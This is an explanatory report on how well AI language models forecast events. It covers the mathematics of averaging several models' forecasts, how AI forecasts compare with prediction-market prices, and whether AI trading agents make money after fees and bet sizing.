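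In a second experiment, GPT-4 and Claude 2 received the human median and could then revise their forecasts. GPT-4's Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Averaging the model's forecast with the human median gave better scores, 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2. So these models did use the human forecasts, but they weighted them less well than a plain average did.

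### Why averaging helps

The standard explanation is a formula that Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994 for neural networks. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, apply it to language models. For a single question with outcome y and N forecasts whose average is p̄,

(p̄ − y)² = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − y)² − (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²

The left side is the squared error of the average forecast. The first term on the right is the average squared error of the members. The second, called diversity, is the average squared distance of the members' forecasts from their own average. The formula follows from writing each pᵢ − y as (pᵢ − p̄) + (p̄ − y), squaring it and averaging over the members. The cross terms disappear because deviations from an average add up to zero.

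Here are three pairs of forecasts for an event that happens.

| Forecasts | Members' average error | Diversity | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 50% and 90% | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 40% and 80% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

Since diversity is never negative, the average forecast's squared error can't be larger than the mean squared error of its members, but it can easily be larger than the best member's. This happens in all three rows.

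The table also shows why diversity is not good in itself. Diversity is four times as high in the second row as in the first, but the combined forecast is no better because the members' errors rise by as much as diversity does. In the third row, the diversity comes from one bad forecast, and the combined forecast is worse. Douven (2026) points out in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that the formula is true by algebra, so it can't show that making a crowd more diverse will make it more accurate. The benefit of combining models depends on whether they tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions.

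### How many forecasters a group is worth

Error correlation measures this tendency. Suppose that N forecasters are equally good and that none of them leans consistently towards Yes or No. Define each one's error as the difference between the forecast and the true chance of the event. Let σ² be the variance of each forecaster's errors and ρ the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. The variance of the average error is then the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

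(Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²) / N² = σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

If the errors were independent, M forecasters would have an average error with variance σ²/M. Setting the two equal and solving for M gives the effective number of forecasters:

M = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.70, M is 10/7.3, or about 1.4. With a correlation of 0.40, it is 10/4.6, or about 2.2. As N grows, the 1 in the denominator becomes negligible and M approaches 1/ρ.

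| Error correlation | 2 forecasters | 5 | 10 | 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.40 | 1.43 | 1.92 | 2.17 | 2.46 | 2.50 |
| 0.70 | 1.18 | 1.32 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

If each forecaster is typically off by 10 percentage points, the average of ten forecasters is off by about 3 points when their errors are independent, 7 points when the correlation between errors is 0.40, and 8.5 points when it is 0.70. At 0.70, an unlimited number of forecasters would only reduce the error to 8.4 points. Errors should be especially highly correlated between copies of the same model, which may be why ten copies of Llama gained nothing by trading with one another in the experiment described at the start.

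The formula doesn't account for bias that all the forecasters share. If they all put the probability of Yes ten percentage points too high, their average is also ten points too high, however many forecasters there are.

Researchers usually can't observe an event's true chance, so they measure errors against the outcome instead. This makes the measured correlation between errors higher than the ρ in the formula. When an event with a 50% chance happens, for example, even perfect forecasters all miss by 50 points in the same direction. No method, including averaging, can remove this shared error.

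In epidemic forecasting, even a large group of models can make similar errors. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (Dudley and Eisenberg, 2026) examined models that predicted weekly COVID-19 cases for a project run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The average correlation between two models' errors was about 0.60, and many pairs were above 0.95. By the formula, 28 models with an average correlation of 0.60 are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones.

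The project's ensemble combined 28 models between April 2020 and November 2021. Its average error was 66% of a simple baseline's, compared with 67% for the best single model and 87% for the median one. The ensemble was far better than a typical member, and nobody had to know in advance which model would be best. Dudley and Eisenberg nevertheless present the result as disappointing because the ensemble barely beat its best member.

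### Dividing five forecasts among several models

If repeated forecasts from the same model help so little, a bot maker with a fixed budget should probably spread it over several models. Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting startup Mantic ran a retrospective test of how to do this, using 113 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus's Q2 2025 tournament. They used four general-purpose models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5) and a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with extra training on other forecasting questions.

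Each of the five models forecast every question three times, using a fixed prompt that contained research collected beforehand. Five forecasts can be divided among the five models in 101 ways if no model supplies more than three. For each of these mixes, the forecasts were averaged, and the result was capped at 5% and 95% and scored with the Metaculus baseline score.

The best mix used four of the five models. The researchers measured each model's contribution by removing it and searching for the best mix of the others.

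| Model | Forecasts in the best mix | Points lost without the model |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b with forecasting training | 2 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | less than 0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | less than 0.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 0 |

Grok 4 was the hardest model to replace in the combined forecast, although it ranked third on its own. Its probabilities differed more from Gemini's than GPT-5's or Kimi's did. GPT-5 and Gemini gave such similar forecasts that either could largely replace the other.

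They also tried giving each model any share of the weight, rather than only fifths. Mixing GPT-5 and Gemini gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two. Adding the specially trained model gained about 2.7 points. The best mix of these three gave 56% of the weight to the specially trained model, 26% to Gemini and 18% to GPT-5. With Grok 4 in place of GPT-5, the best mix gave 48% to the specially trained model and 26% to each of the others.

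The paper states that the best division never assigns all five forecasts to one model. The search over 101 mixes is not evidence for this, because it limited each model to three forecasts. The experiment with free shares is better evidence, because it allowed one model to get all the weight.

The search also doesn't quite represent a budget of five forecasts, because each forecast in a mix is the average of a model's three runs, given a fifth of the weight. The best mix therefore draws on twelve runs, and a bot that made only five would get noisier results.

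The differences in the table are small for a sample of 113 questions. If the scores of two mixes typically differed by 10 points on a question, the standard error of the average difference would be 0.9 points, so even Grok 4's contribution of 1.7 points would be less than two standard errors from zero. Aitchison and colleagues give no confidence intervals and treat the ranking of the contributions as more reliable than their sizes. The ranking seems uncertain too, because they chose the best mix using the same questions they scored it on.

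The general finding that models with similar scores are worth mixing if their forecasts differ is more believable than the case for any particular model, because theory predicts it. At least one competitor already builds a bot this way. Nostreambot, the best open-source entry in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, includes Grok because its forecasts correlate weakly with those of the other models. It finished 11th, which is a good result but doesn't show whether including Grok helped.

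All five models in the experiment received the same research in their prompts, so one misleading article could cause errors in all of them. Bots that do their own research might therefore have less correlated errors.

### Bigger teams of bots

The Metaculus tournaments include many such bots. For spring 2026, Metaculus calculated how bot teams of different sizes would have compared with the Pros. It used its usual ranking to form the teams, taking the best bot, the best two and so on, up to all 173.

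The top bot alone scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, with the team of four scoring best. Scores got worse as teams grew from ten bots to about fifty, then hardly changed.

Metaculus warns that the results for teams of one to ten bots are too noisy to show that any team size is better than another. Adding a second bot raised the score by about 2.5 points, while the margin of error for the official ten-bot team was 3.6 points. The one-bot and two-bot scores come from the same questions, so the margin of error on their difference is probably smaller, but the gain could still be luck. The decline in scores beyond ten bots is clearer.

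High correlation alone can't explain this decline, because adding equally good forecasters never increases the expected error of an average, though it may barely reduce it. The extra bots must have been less accurate or shared a bias that the top ten did not have. About sixty of the 173 bots were Metaculus's own single-prompt bots, so more than a third of the forecasts in a median of the whole field come from similar bots. Metaculus suggests that future tests look for bots that complement each other instead of adding the next one in the ranking.

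### When the best model does better alone

Combining models barely improved forecasts in a tournament about business ventures. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) had models predict which of 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. The models made all their predictions within three days in autumn 2025, while the projects were still raising funds, so the outcomes were not yet known.

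Each model read anonymous summaries of about 500 words and compared every pair of projects in both orders, for 870 comparisons in total. Projects were ranked by number of wins, and the score was the correlation between this ranking and the final ranking by money raised.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 |
| Best of three investors with MBA training | 0.45 |
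| 346 managers combined | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini | 0.77 |
| The three best models | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and the best investor | 0.67 |

One pair of models did better than Gemini, the best single model, but the difference of 0.03 was not significant. Every larger group did worse than Gemini alone, including the group of all the models. Csaszar and colleagues conclude that, for this task, choosing the best model is better than combining models by averaging or voting.

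The same theory that favours mixing can explain this result. Suppose that two forecasters have typical errors σ₁ and σ₂, with the first one better. The variance of their average error is (σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂)/4. This is smaller than σ₁², the variance for the better forecaster alone, only if

r² + 2ρr < 3, where r = σ₂/σ₁

The table shows the largest r at which averaging still helps, expressed as the percentage by which the weaker forecaster's typical error exceeds the better one's.

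| Error correlation | How much larger the weaker one's error can be |
|---|---|
| 0 | 73% |
| 0.40 | 38% |
| 0.70 | 17% |
| 0.90 | 5% |

When errors are highly correlated, a second model is worth including only if it is almost as good as the first. In the venture tournament, all the models judged the same short summaries, so they could not contribute separate research. Most of the GPT-5 variants also produced nearly the same rankings, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97. Because the models also varied a lot in accuracy, the best one should do better alone than in a combination. Accuracy varied widely in the silicon crowd too, with Brier scores ranging from 0.15 for GPT-4 to 0.38 for Cohere's model Coral.

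In the Mantic experiment, by contrast, the models' individual scores were within a few points of each other, so even a moderate difference in their errors was enough for combining them to help. The ten best Metaculus bots also had similar scores, and each had done its own research. Expanding the group from 10 bots to 173 added much weaker ones, and the average got worse, as the formula predicts.

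Comparing an average with the best single model gives the single model an unfair advantage, because researchers know which model was best only once the results are in. With 30 projects, luck has a large influence on which model comes first. When Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test on 26 other projects, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort reached 0.69 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.63. The correlation between the models' rankings in the two tests was only 0.54. Somebody who had picked Gemini because of the first test would have done well in the second, but not best. A fairer comparison would choose the model on one set of projects and test it against the average on another.

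They also used the second set to test whether running a cheap model repeatedly could make up for its weakness. They ran four models ten times each and added up the wins. Three improved slightly and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.46 to 0.30, so the average change was close to zero. None of the four caught up with the best models. They attribute this to runs of the same model sharing most of their errors. If the correlation between runs' errors is 0.90, ten runs are worth only 1.1 independent runs. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but the results are consistent with them.

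### Giving models different weights

A plain average gives a weak model as much influence as a strong one. If the weights can differ, the best combination is in principle at least as good as the best member, since that member could get all the weight. In the example with two forecasters, the weaker one should get a positive weight if ρ is less than σ₁/σ₂ and a negative weight if ρ is greater. A negative weight helps when the two share a mistake and the weaker forecaster makes it more strongly, because subtracting some of the weaker forecast cancels part of the shared mistake.

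Douven tested learned weights for combining forecasts from 15 models, from the small Mistral 7B to Claude Opus 4.6, using resolved questions from Manifold. The models could not search for news. He fitted the weights on 160 questions that resolved before September 2025 and tested them on 94 that resolved later, after every model's training data ended. He used both logistic regression, which gives each model a fixed weight, and a small neural network.

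| Method | Brier score | Chance of ranking a true statement above a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.313 | 49.8% |
| Neural network | 0.264 | 65.7% |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 | 63.3% |

Both methods beat the plain average and every individual model. Douven attributes this to diversity, because the size of a model's weight in the regression correlated with how independent its errors were (0.48) but hardly at all with its accuracy (−0.08). Nine of the 15 models got negative weights. With only 15 models, the correlation of 0.48 falls just short of statistical significance.

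Much of the gain probably came simply from moving forecasts towards 50%. The models were badly overconfident, so any method that did this would have improved the score. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, better than the plain average, the neural network and every individual model. Douven also reports a formula that uses only two of the models and scores 0.243, almost as well as the regression. It can't produce a forecast below 27% or above 73%.

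Making the forecasts less extreme can't explain the whole improvement, because it doesn't change their order. The plain average was no better than a coin toss at ranking true statements above false ones, and both learned methods did better. Comparing the learned methods with a Platt-scaled plain average would show how much the weights add beyond correcting the average's confidence.

Learned weights are also less practical because they need many resolved questions for the exact models in use. Douven had about eleven training questions for each weight, and the models may have seen some of the answers in their own training. Bot makers who replace their models every few months would have to learn new weights each time, while a plain average of three or four good models needs past results only to pick the models.

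## Can an AI forecast improve on a market price?

A market price is also a combined forecast, in which traders with more money or stronger convictions have more influence. In most tests, AI systems have forecast about as well as prices in small or newly opened markets, and worse than prices in busy markets or markets close to settlement. Some researchers have found that a weighted average of an AI forecast and the price is more accurate than the price alone, but this doesn't always work.

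### Why a price is hard to beat

A market price can reflect anything any trader knows, including polls, statistical models and other people's forecasts. It also moves quickly when there is news. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a contract on whether xAI would release Grok 4 before the end of 2025. On June 27, Elon Musk announced that the release would come just after July 4, and the price jumped to between 95 and 99 cents.

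An AI that reads the announcement a day later will also forecast about 97%, which is a good forecast but no improvement on the price. To do better than the market, it has to find something the traders missed or interpret the same news better than they did.

Researchers compare AI forecasts with market prices in three ways. If the AI forecasts without knowing the price, matching the market's accuracy is impressive, because the AI has independently worked out roughly what the traders know collectively. If the price is in its prompt, the AI can match the market by repeating the price, so a tie is not evidence of forecasting ability. Researchers can also combine the AI's forecast and the price with a formula to test whether the forecast contains information that the price lacks. A forecast can contain such information even if it is less accurate than the price.

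### Forecasts made without the price

Without access to news, AI models have difficulty beating even a very simple benchmark. Li and colleagues compared six models with the base rate, the overall share of Yes outcomes, rather than with Polymarket prices. On questions that resolved after June 2025, the four Claude models beat the base rate's Brier score by only 0.024 to 0.033. The larger Qwen model did not differ significantly from the base rate, and the smaller one did worse than it. Newer Claude models were no better than older ones, and Opus 4.6 scored worse than Opus 4.1 by a small but statistically significant 0.009.

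Search makes a large difference. The AIA Forecaster, built by a research group at the hedge fund Bridgewater, runs ten agents on each question. Each agent decides what to search for and can follow up on what it finds. A supervisor agent looks for disagreements among the ten, such as conflicting claims about how often something has happened before, and runs its own searches to settle them. The system uses the supervisor's revised forecast only if the supervisor is highly confident in it. Otherwise, it averages the ten forecasts.

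The last step is Platt scaling. The system multiplies the logit by √3, so a forecast of 70% becomes 81%. On 498 ForecastBench questions, averaging ten runs instead of using one improved the Brier score from 0.118 to 0.114, and Platt scaling then improved it to 0.108.

In August 2025, Alur and colleagues tested the system on markets that were still open, so no answers could leak. They withheld the prices and blocked the main prediction market sites. By August 26, 64 of the markets had closed, and the system's Brier score on them was 0.100, compared with 0.111 for the market price. Without search, it scored 0.361, much worse than always answering 50%.

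A lead of 0.011 on 64 questions could easily be due to chance. If the two squared errors typically differed by 0.15 on a question, the standard error of the average difference would be 0.15/√64, or about 0.019. The markets also closed within eleven days of the forecasts, so they may not be typical.

A newer test gave a similar result. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, wrote or collected 287 questions dated July 1, 2026. They had eight models forecast them with and without search, limited to material from before that date. For 54 of the questions, they could compare the models with the price on Polymarket about a minute before the cutoff. They report results on the Brier Index, which ForecastBench also uses:

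BI = 100 × (1 − √Brier)

A Brier score of 0.16, for example, gives an index of 60.

Without search, all eight models scored 1.8 to 10.8 points below the market. With full search, six of them scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it. Leaked answers probably explain little of this improvement, because across all 287 questions, using only an archive of pages saved before the cutoff gave about four fifths of the benefit of full search.

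This is decent evidence that search closes most of the gap, but weak evidence that any model beat the market. At an index of about 60, a lead of 2.7 points is a difference of 0.021 in Brier score, about the same as the standard error on 54 questions, which is roughly 0.020 by the same calculation as before.

The market was also at a disadvantage on some questions because its price was a forecast of something slightly different. Wang and colleagues wrote 21 of the 54 questions themselves and then matched them to Polymarket contracts, but 19 of those contracts had a different settlement source or rule for postponed events.

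The models with the best index were not always the best calibrated. Across all 287 questions with full search, GPT-6 Astra scored 58.4 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 57.5, but their expected calibration errors were 0.058 and 0.110. With this many forecasts sorted into ten groups, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get an error of roughly 0.05 or 0.06 by chance, so GPT-6 Astra's probabilities show no clear sign of miscalibration. Claude Opus 5.5's probabilities do show clear miscalibration, which matters to anyone who uses them to decide how much to bet.

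Search doesn't help when the public information is misleading. One question was whether Disney's live-action *Moana* would earn more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend. The models found industry forecasts well above that figure and gave probabilities of 72% to 99%. The film earned $43.1 million, less than every published forecast. Traders who read the same forecasts would probably have made the same mistake, so an AI has no advantage over a market in such cases.

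### When the price is in the prompt

Alur and colleagues also tested how much their system gained from seeing the price. They used the 76 ForecastBench questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The table gives Brier scores.

| Forecaster | Without the price | With the price |
|---|---|---|
| Model without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Agents with search | 0.085 | 0.075 |
| Price alone | – | 0.096 |

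The model without search was more accurate with the market price in its prompt, but it would have done better still by copying the price exactly. Most of its improvement came from the traders, so its score of 0.103 alone might overstate its own forecasting ability.

Copying the market price can't explain the results of the agents with search, because they scored better than the price even when they didn't have access to it. The most direct way to detect copying is to compare the same system with and without the price. A high correlation with the price doesn't prove copying, since two good forecasters will often agree.

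The AIA Forecaster's lead of 0.021 over the market price is uncertain. Superforecasters scored slightly better than the system on the same 76 questions (0.074), and even their lead over the market was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.069). ForecastBench's prices are also ten days old when forecasts are due, and the agents could apparently search for news from those ten days.

Prophet Arena, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues built from Kalshi events, gives every model the same news summaries and the latest prices. The results below cover events that resolved before October 11, 2025, so they don't include any models from 2026.

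| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Average return on $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | $0.94 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | $0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | $0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | $0.88 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | $0.81 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 | $0.90 |

GPT-5's Brier score is 0.003 better than the market's, and each score has a margin of error of about 0.006. GPT-5 was given the market price, so it could have come this close by copying the price with small adjustments. The other four models would have scored better by repeating the price. In a smaller test on 100 of the events, models that received only market data did almost as well on average as models that also had the news, and better than models that had only the news.

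All five models had a smaller calibration error than the market, which suggests that they corrected some systematic error in the prices. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much about individual questions, as the 33% bot showed.

The return comes from a rule that bets one dollar per contract on whichever side is underpriced according to the model's forecast. If Yes costs 40 cents and the forecast is 45%, the rule buys 2.5 Yes shares, which have an expected payout of $1.13 under that forecast. It would make the same bet if the forecast were 90%. The forecast therefore affects the return only by being above or below the price, so a model can rank higher on return than on Brier score. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, had a worse Brier score than Grok 4 but a better return, although the margins of error on their returns overlap.

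All five models lost money on average under this rule, since a return below $1 is a loss. The market's $0.90 is a poor baseline because a forecaster that agrees with every price has no reason to prefer either side, and the rule breaks ties by buying Yes.

Yang and colleagues also found that models usually gave lower probabilities than the market to events that happened, and they describe the models as conservative. This comparison is a little unfair to the models, because a forecaster who gives higher probabilities always looks better on events that happened. A test of whether the models were too cautious would also need to include similar events that didn't happen.

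### Mixing the forecast with the price

The simplest way to combine an AI forecast with a market price is a weighted average, with weight w on the forecast and 1 − w on the price. If w = 1/3, a price of 60% and a forecast of 90% combine to 70%.

The formula for averaging models, adapted to unequal weights, shows when this helps. Let A be the AI's Brier score, M the market's, and D the average squared distance between the AI's forecasts and the prices. Then

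Brier score of the mix = wA + (1 − w)M − w(1 − w)D

and the best weight for the AI is

w = (D − (A − M)) / 2D

The best weight on the AI's forecast is positive only if the AI's deficit, A − M, is smaller than D. If the AI's disagreements with the price were pure noise, its deficit would equal D and the best weight would be zero. A smaller deficit means that the AI tends to differ from the price in the right direction, even if it usually differs by too much.

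Alur and colleagues tried combining the AIA Forecaster's forecasts with market prices on a harder set of 322 questions about politics, economics and technology. They left out markets with fewer than 5,000 contracts traded and made forecasts on five dates for each question, or 1,610 in total. The AIA Forecaster did worse than the market (p = 0.057), but the best mix gave it a third of the weight and beat the market price alone.

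*ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, tested mixes of the market price and the average forecast of four models. The price alone was slightly better than the best mix.

| | AIA Forecaster | Average of four models in ForecastGym |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score of the AI | 0.126 | 0.219 |
| Brier score of the market | 0.111 | 0.176 |
| AI's deficit | 0.015 | 0.043 |
| D implied by the published mixes | 0.045 | 0.034 |
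| Best mix reported | 0.106 | 0.179 |

The formula explains both results. The AIA Forecaster's deficit was about a third of D, so its forecasts added information. At the last time point at which they forecast, the four models in ForecastGym had a deficit larger than D, so any positive weight on them made the combined forecast worse. Over all time points, their deficit and D were both about 0.025, and a mix that gave the models a fifth of the weight scored 0.200, compared with 0.199 for the market alone.

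The gain from mixing in the AIA Forecaster was small, about 0.005, and may be less certain than the published interval for its weight (0.12 to 0.47) indicates. Five forecasts about the same event tend to be right or wrong together, so the interval is too narrow if it treats them as independent. In the worst case, with perfect correlation, it should be more than twice as wide and would include zero.

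On the 76 easier questions, the best mix put 87% of the weight on the AIA Forecaster and the rest on the market price. When tested on questions left out of the fit, the mix scored slightly worse than the system alone (0.079 against 0.075). This isn't surprising, since the system had already used the price to make its forecasts.

A model can also use the market price when making its forecast. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studies mention markets, where people bet on whether a speaker will use a particular word, for example on a company's earnings call. In a test on historical data, models produced better-calibrated forecasts when the prompt presented the market's probability as a baseline for them to evaluate. This helped most when the price was far from both 0% and 100%. Averaging the model's answer with the price improved the forecasts further.

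### New markets and uncertain prices

The age of a market matters because an early price may come from only a few trades. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 Kalshi markets at five points between opening and closing. The models could search the web but didn't receive the market price.

Accuracy was measured with the Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the market's. A score of +0.10 means the model's Brier score was 10% lower than the market's, and a negative score means the market did better.

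| Model | Just after opening | 25% | 50% | 75% | Just before closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.167 | +0.059 | −0.136 | −0.165 | −0.829 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +0.118 | −0.022 | −0.311 | −0.579 | −0.942 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.085 | −0.095 | −0.344 | −0.595 | −0.960 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.084 | −0.250 | −0.373 | −0.510 | −0.734 |

Four of the ten models beat the market just after it opened. A quarter of the way through, only Claude was still ahead, and from the halfway point all ten were behind. The typical market was open for 89 days, so Claude's advantage lasted at least three weeks.

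Lee and colleagues give no margins of error. If the opening prices had a Brier score of around 0.2, Claude's first lead was about 0.033, which is probably two or three standard errors on 150 questions. Its lead at 25% would be only about one standard error. Claude was also the best of ten models, so some of its lead is probably luck. The search tool's date filter may also have let in later information. The general decline over time is more convincing than any single lead, because it appears in nearly every model's results.

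But the skill score exaggerates the decline. When a well-calibrated price is 50%, the market's expected Brier score is 0.25, and an AI that is wrong by ten percentage points has an expected score of 0.26, for a skill score of −0.04. When the price is 95%, the market's expected score is 0.0475, and an AI that says 85% has an expected score of 0.0575, for a skill score of −0.21. The same ten-point mistake lowers the skill score about five times as much at 95% because the score is measured relative to the market's own error, which is smaller there.

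Prophet Arena shows the same pattern with ordinary Brier scores. Several leading models beat the market on forecasts made far in advance, but the market was better shortly before settlement. The models could have avoided falling behind by copying the latest prices, which were in their prompts. Yang and colleagues left forecasts from the last three hours out of their main results because those mostly tested how quickly each side got the news.

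Models also do relatively well when the price is near 50%. In *TimeSeek*, seven of the ten models beat the market when the price was between 40% and 60%, but all ten did worse than the market when it was below 10% or above 90%. Claude disagreed with the price by more than 20 percentage points in 68 of the cases in the middle range, and its forecast was better than the market's in 81% of them. It disagreed by that much in 81 cases where the price was near certain, and its forecast was better in only 20% of those.

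This suggests using the AI's forecast early or when the price is near 50%, and using the price otherwise. But Lee and colleagues found these patterns in the same data they would use to test the policy, so it would have to be tested on new markets. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) is about the more general problem of using past results to identify when a model's forecast improves on an external one.

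### Liquidity, topic and timing

In a liquid market, people can trade large amounts without moving the price much. They have more to gain from correcting mistakes, so the prices should be harder to beat. The evidence weakly supports this. The AIA Forecaster lost to the market on questions with at least 5,000 contracts traded and beat it on the ForecastBench questions, some of which came from play-money or forecasting sites with no real money at stake. In Wang and colleagues' test, where the best models roughly tied with Polymarket, half of the Polymarket contracts had less than about $10,400 in total trading.

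These tests also differ in their topics, dates and models, so they can't isolate the effect of liquidity. The AIA Forecaster roughly tied with the markets in its live test but did worse on the 322 questions, although both sets had passed the same trading filter. A better test would use one AI and one set of questions, grouped by how much people had traded before each forecast. Total volume is a poor substitute because much of the trading may happen after the forecast.

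The results by topic are even less reliable. In *TimeSeek*, which had only 30 markets for each topic, all ten models lost to the market on politics and finance, while Claude won on sports (+0.294) and economic statistics (+0.163). In finance, traders can price contracts about share prices or exchange rates using much larger markets that move every second, and an AI that searches the web a few times presumably can't keep up. Comparisons by topic can also be unstable. In Li and colleagues' results, geopolitics was Opus 4.1's best topic (Brier score 0.102) and Opus 4.6's worst (0.229), on the same 34 questions.

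Search can also make forecasts worse on some topics. In *TimeSeek*, GPT-5.2 almost matched the market on politics without search, with a skill score of −0.005, but scored −0.484 with search. Averaged over the ten models, search slightly worsened forecasts on politics and greatly improved them on economic statistics. This may be because searches for economic statistics often find recent data and official guidance, while searches for political news find a lot of speculation.

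Finally, the comparison depends on when researchers read the price. Douven compared Manifold prices on 208 questions with forecasts from models that couldn't search. The models' average forecast had a Brier score of 0.266, 2.7 times as high as the closing prices' score of 0.098 (lower is better). But closing prices include everything that people learned until the market closed, while the models knew nothing from after their training. Against prices from August 2025, the latest training cutoff among the models, the models' score was 2.0 times as high. The models still did clearly worse, but much of the original gap came from the traders' later information.

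Comparing an AI's forecast with an old market price gives the AI an unfair advantage. Suppose the last trade in a quiet market was on Monday at 40 cents, and news on Wednesday raises the true chance to 80%. An AI that reads the news and forecasts 80% on Thursday has an expected Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.32 for Monday's price (lower is better). The AI appears to beat the market, but anyone who tried to buy at 40 cents on Thursday would probably have found that the sellers had read the news too and withdrawn their offers.

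## Do AI agents make money when they trade?

Most AI agents that researchers have tested on prediction markets lost money. Two startups report profits, one of them very large, but little is public about the trades behind them. The agents that lost money may still have forecast well, because to make a profit, a trader has to be more accurate than the market price on the contracts it buys, by enough to cover the cost of trading.

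### How an accurate forecaster can lose

Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and a bot forecasts a 70% chance that it pays out. The price is also a forecast, so the disagreement shows only that at least one of the two is wrong, not that the bot has an advantage of ten cents a share.

If the errors of the bot and the market are independent, and neither leans consistently towards Yes or No, the best estimate lies between them:

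best estimate = price + w × (forecast − price)

w = market's error variance / (market's error variance + bot's error variance)

If the bot is as accurate as the market, w is 1/2 and the best estimate is 65%, so half of the apparent advantage is real. If the bot's error variance is four times the market's, w is 1/5 and the best estimate is 62%.

The bot also has to pay to trade. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap between the best offers to buy and sell is often 2 to 5 cents. Kalshi also charges a fee of 7% × price × (1 − price) on orders that fill immediately, according to *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026). If the best offers are 59 cents to buy and 61 cents to sell, the bot buys at 61 cents and pays a fee of 1.7 cents, for a total of 62.7 cents.

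| | If the bot is exactly right | If both are equally accurate | If the bot's error variance is four times the market's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 70% | 65% | 62% |
| Cost per share | 62.7 cents | 62.7 cents | 62.7 cents |
| Expected profit | +7.3 cents | +2.3 cents | −0.7 cents |

In the last column, mixing the bot's forecast with the price would improve on the price alone, but the bot still loses money by trading on its forecast. The AIA Forecaster's forecasts improved on market prices when mixed with them, and their weight in the best mix was about one third. At that weight, a ten-cent disagreement with the market is worth 3.3 cents, which leaves about 0.7 cents after these costs.

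The calculation overestimates how well most bots do, because they look for the contracts where their forecasts differ most from the price, and those are also the contracts where they are most likely to have made a blunder. Free Systems' *Can AI Reason About Politics?* describes a Kalshi agent that a political scientist built with Claude models over a winter holiday. When he had it sort contracts by apparent advantage, the top one was a bet on Republicans winning both the House and the Senate in 2026. The price was 20%, but the agent forecast 52.9% because it had concluded that the elections had already taken place and the Republicans had won.

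In a tournament, a mistake like this lowers the score on one question, but a trading agent that ranks its bets by disagreement with the market will rank the mistaken bet first. The same article mentions a report that a bot lost $100,000 by buying the wrong week's contract on whether President Trump would say "fake news".

### How much to bet

Even a trader with a real advantage can lose by betting too much. The standard guide is the Kelly rule, which gives the share of a trader's money to stake so that it grows fastest in the long run. For a contract with price q and a true chance p, the share is

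f = (p − q) / (1 − q)

If the price is 60 cents and the chance of winning is 70%, f is 0.10/0.40, or 25%. The formula maximises the expected logarithm of the trader's wealth. Winning multiplies wealth by 1 + f(1 − q)/q, and losing multiplies it by 1 − f.

The rule assumes that p is correct. If the true chance is 65%, the right stake is only 12.5%, and if it is 62%, the right stake is 5%. This table shows what happens to $100 after 50 such bets, one after another, if the bot's win rate exactly matches the true chance and it pays no fees.

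| True chance | Staking 25% each time | Staking a quarter of that |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | $294 | $159 |
| 65% | $98 | $122 |
| 62% | $50 | $104 |

A bot that stakes the full Kelly amount makes no money if it overestimates its advantage by a factor of two, and loses half its money if it overestimates by a factor of five, even though every bet is favourable. Staking a quarter of the Kelly amount gives up some growth when the estimate is right but avoids the losses when it is too high by these factors. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this "quarter Kelly" rule in Raven-Agent, a trading system described in *Beyond Forecasting*.

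The formula also assumes one bet at a time. Ten bets on the temperature in different American cities on the same day can all lose for the same reason, so a trader who sizes each one separately will bet far too much in total.

Finally, a bet ties up money until settlement. Raven-Agent accounts for this by ranking contracts on expected return per month:

monthly return = (p/q − 1) × 30 / days until settlement

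A contract that costs 60 cents and has a 70% chance of paying $1 has an expected return of 16.7%. That return works out to 50% a month if the contract settles in ten days, but 1.7% a month if it settles in 300. The monthly rate is only useful for ranking bets, since nobody can count on finding an equally good one every ten days. But the difference in rates helps explain why a large pricing error can persist when the event is far away.

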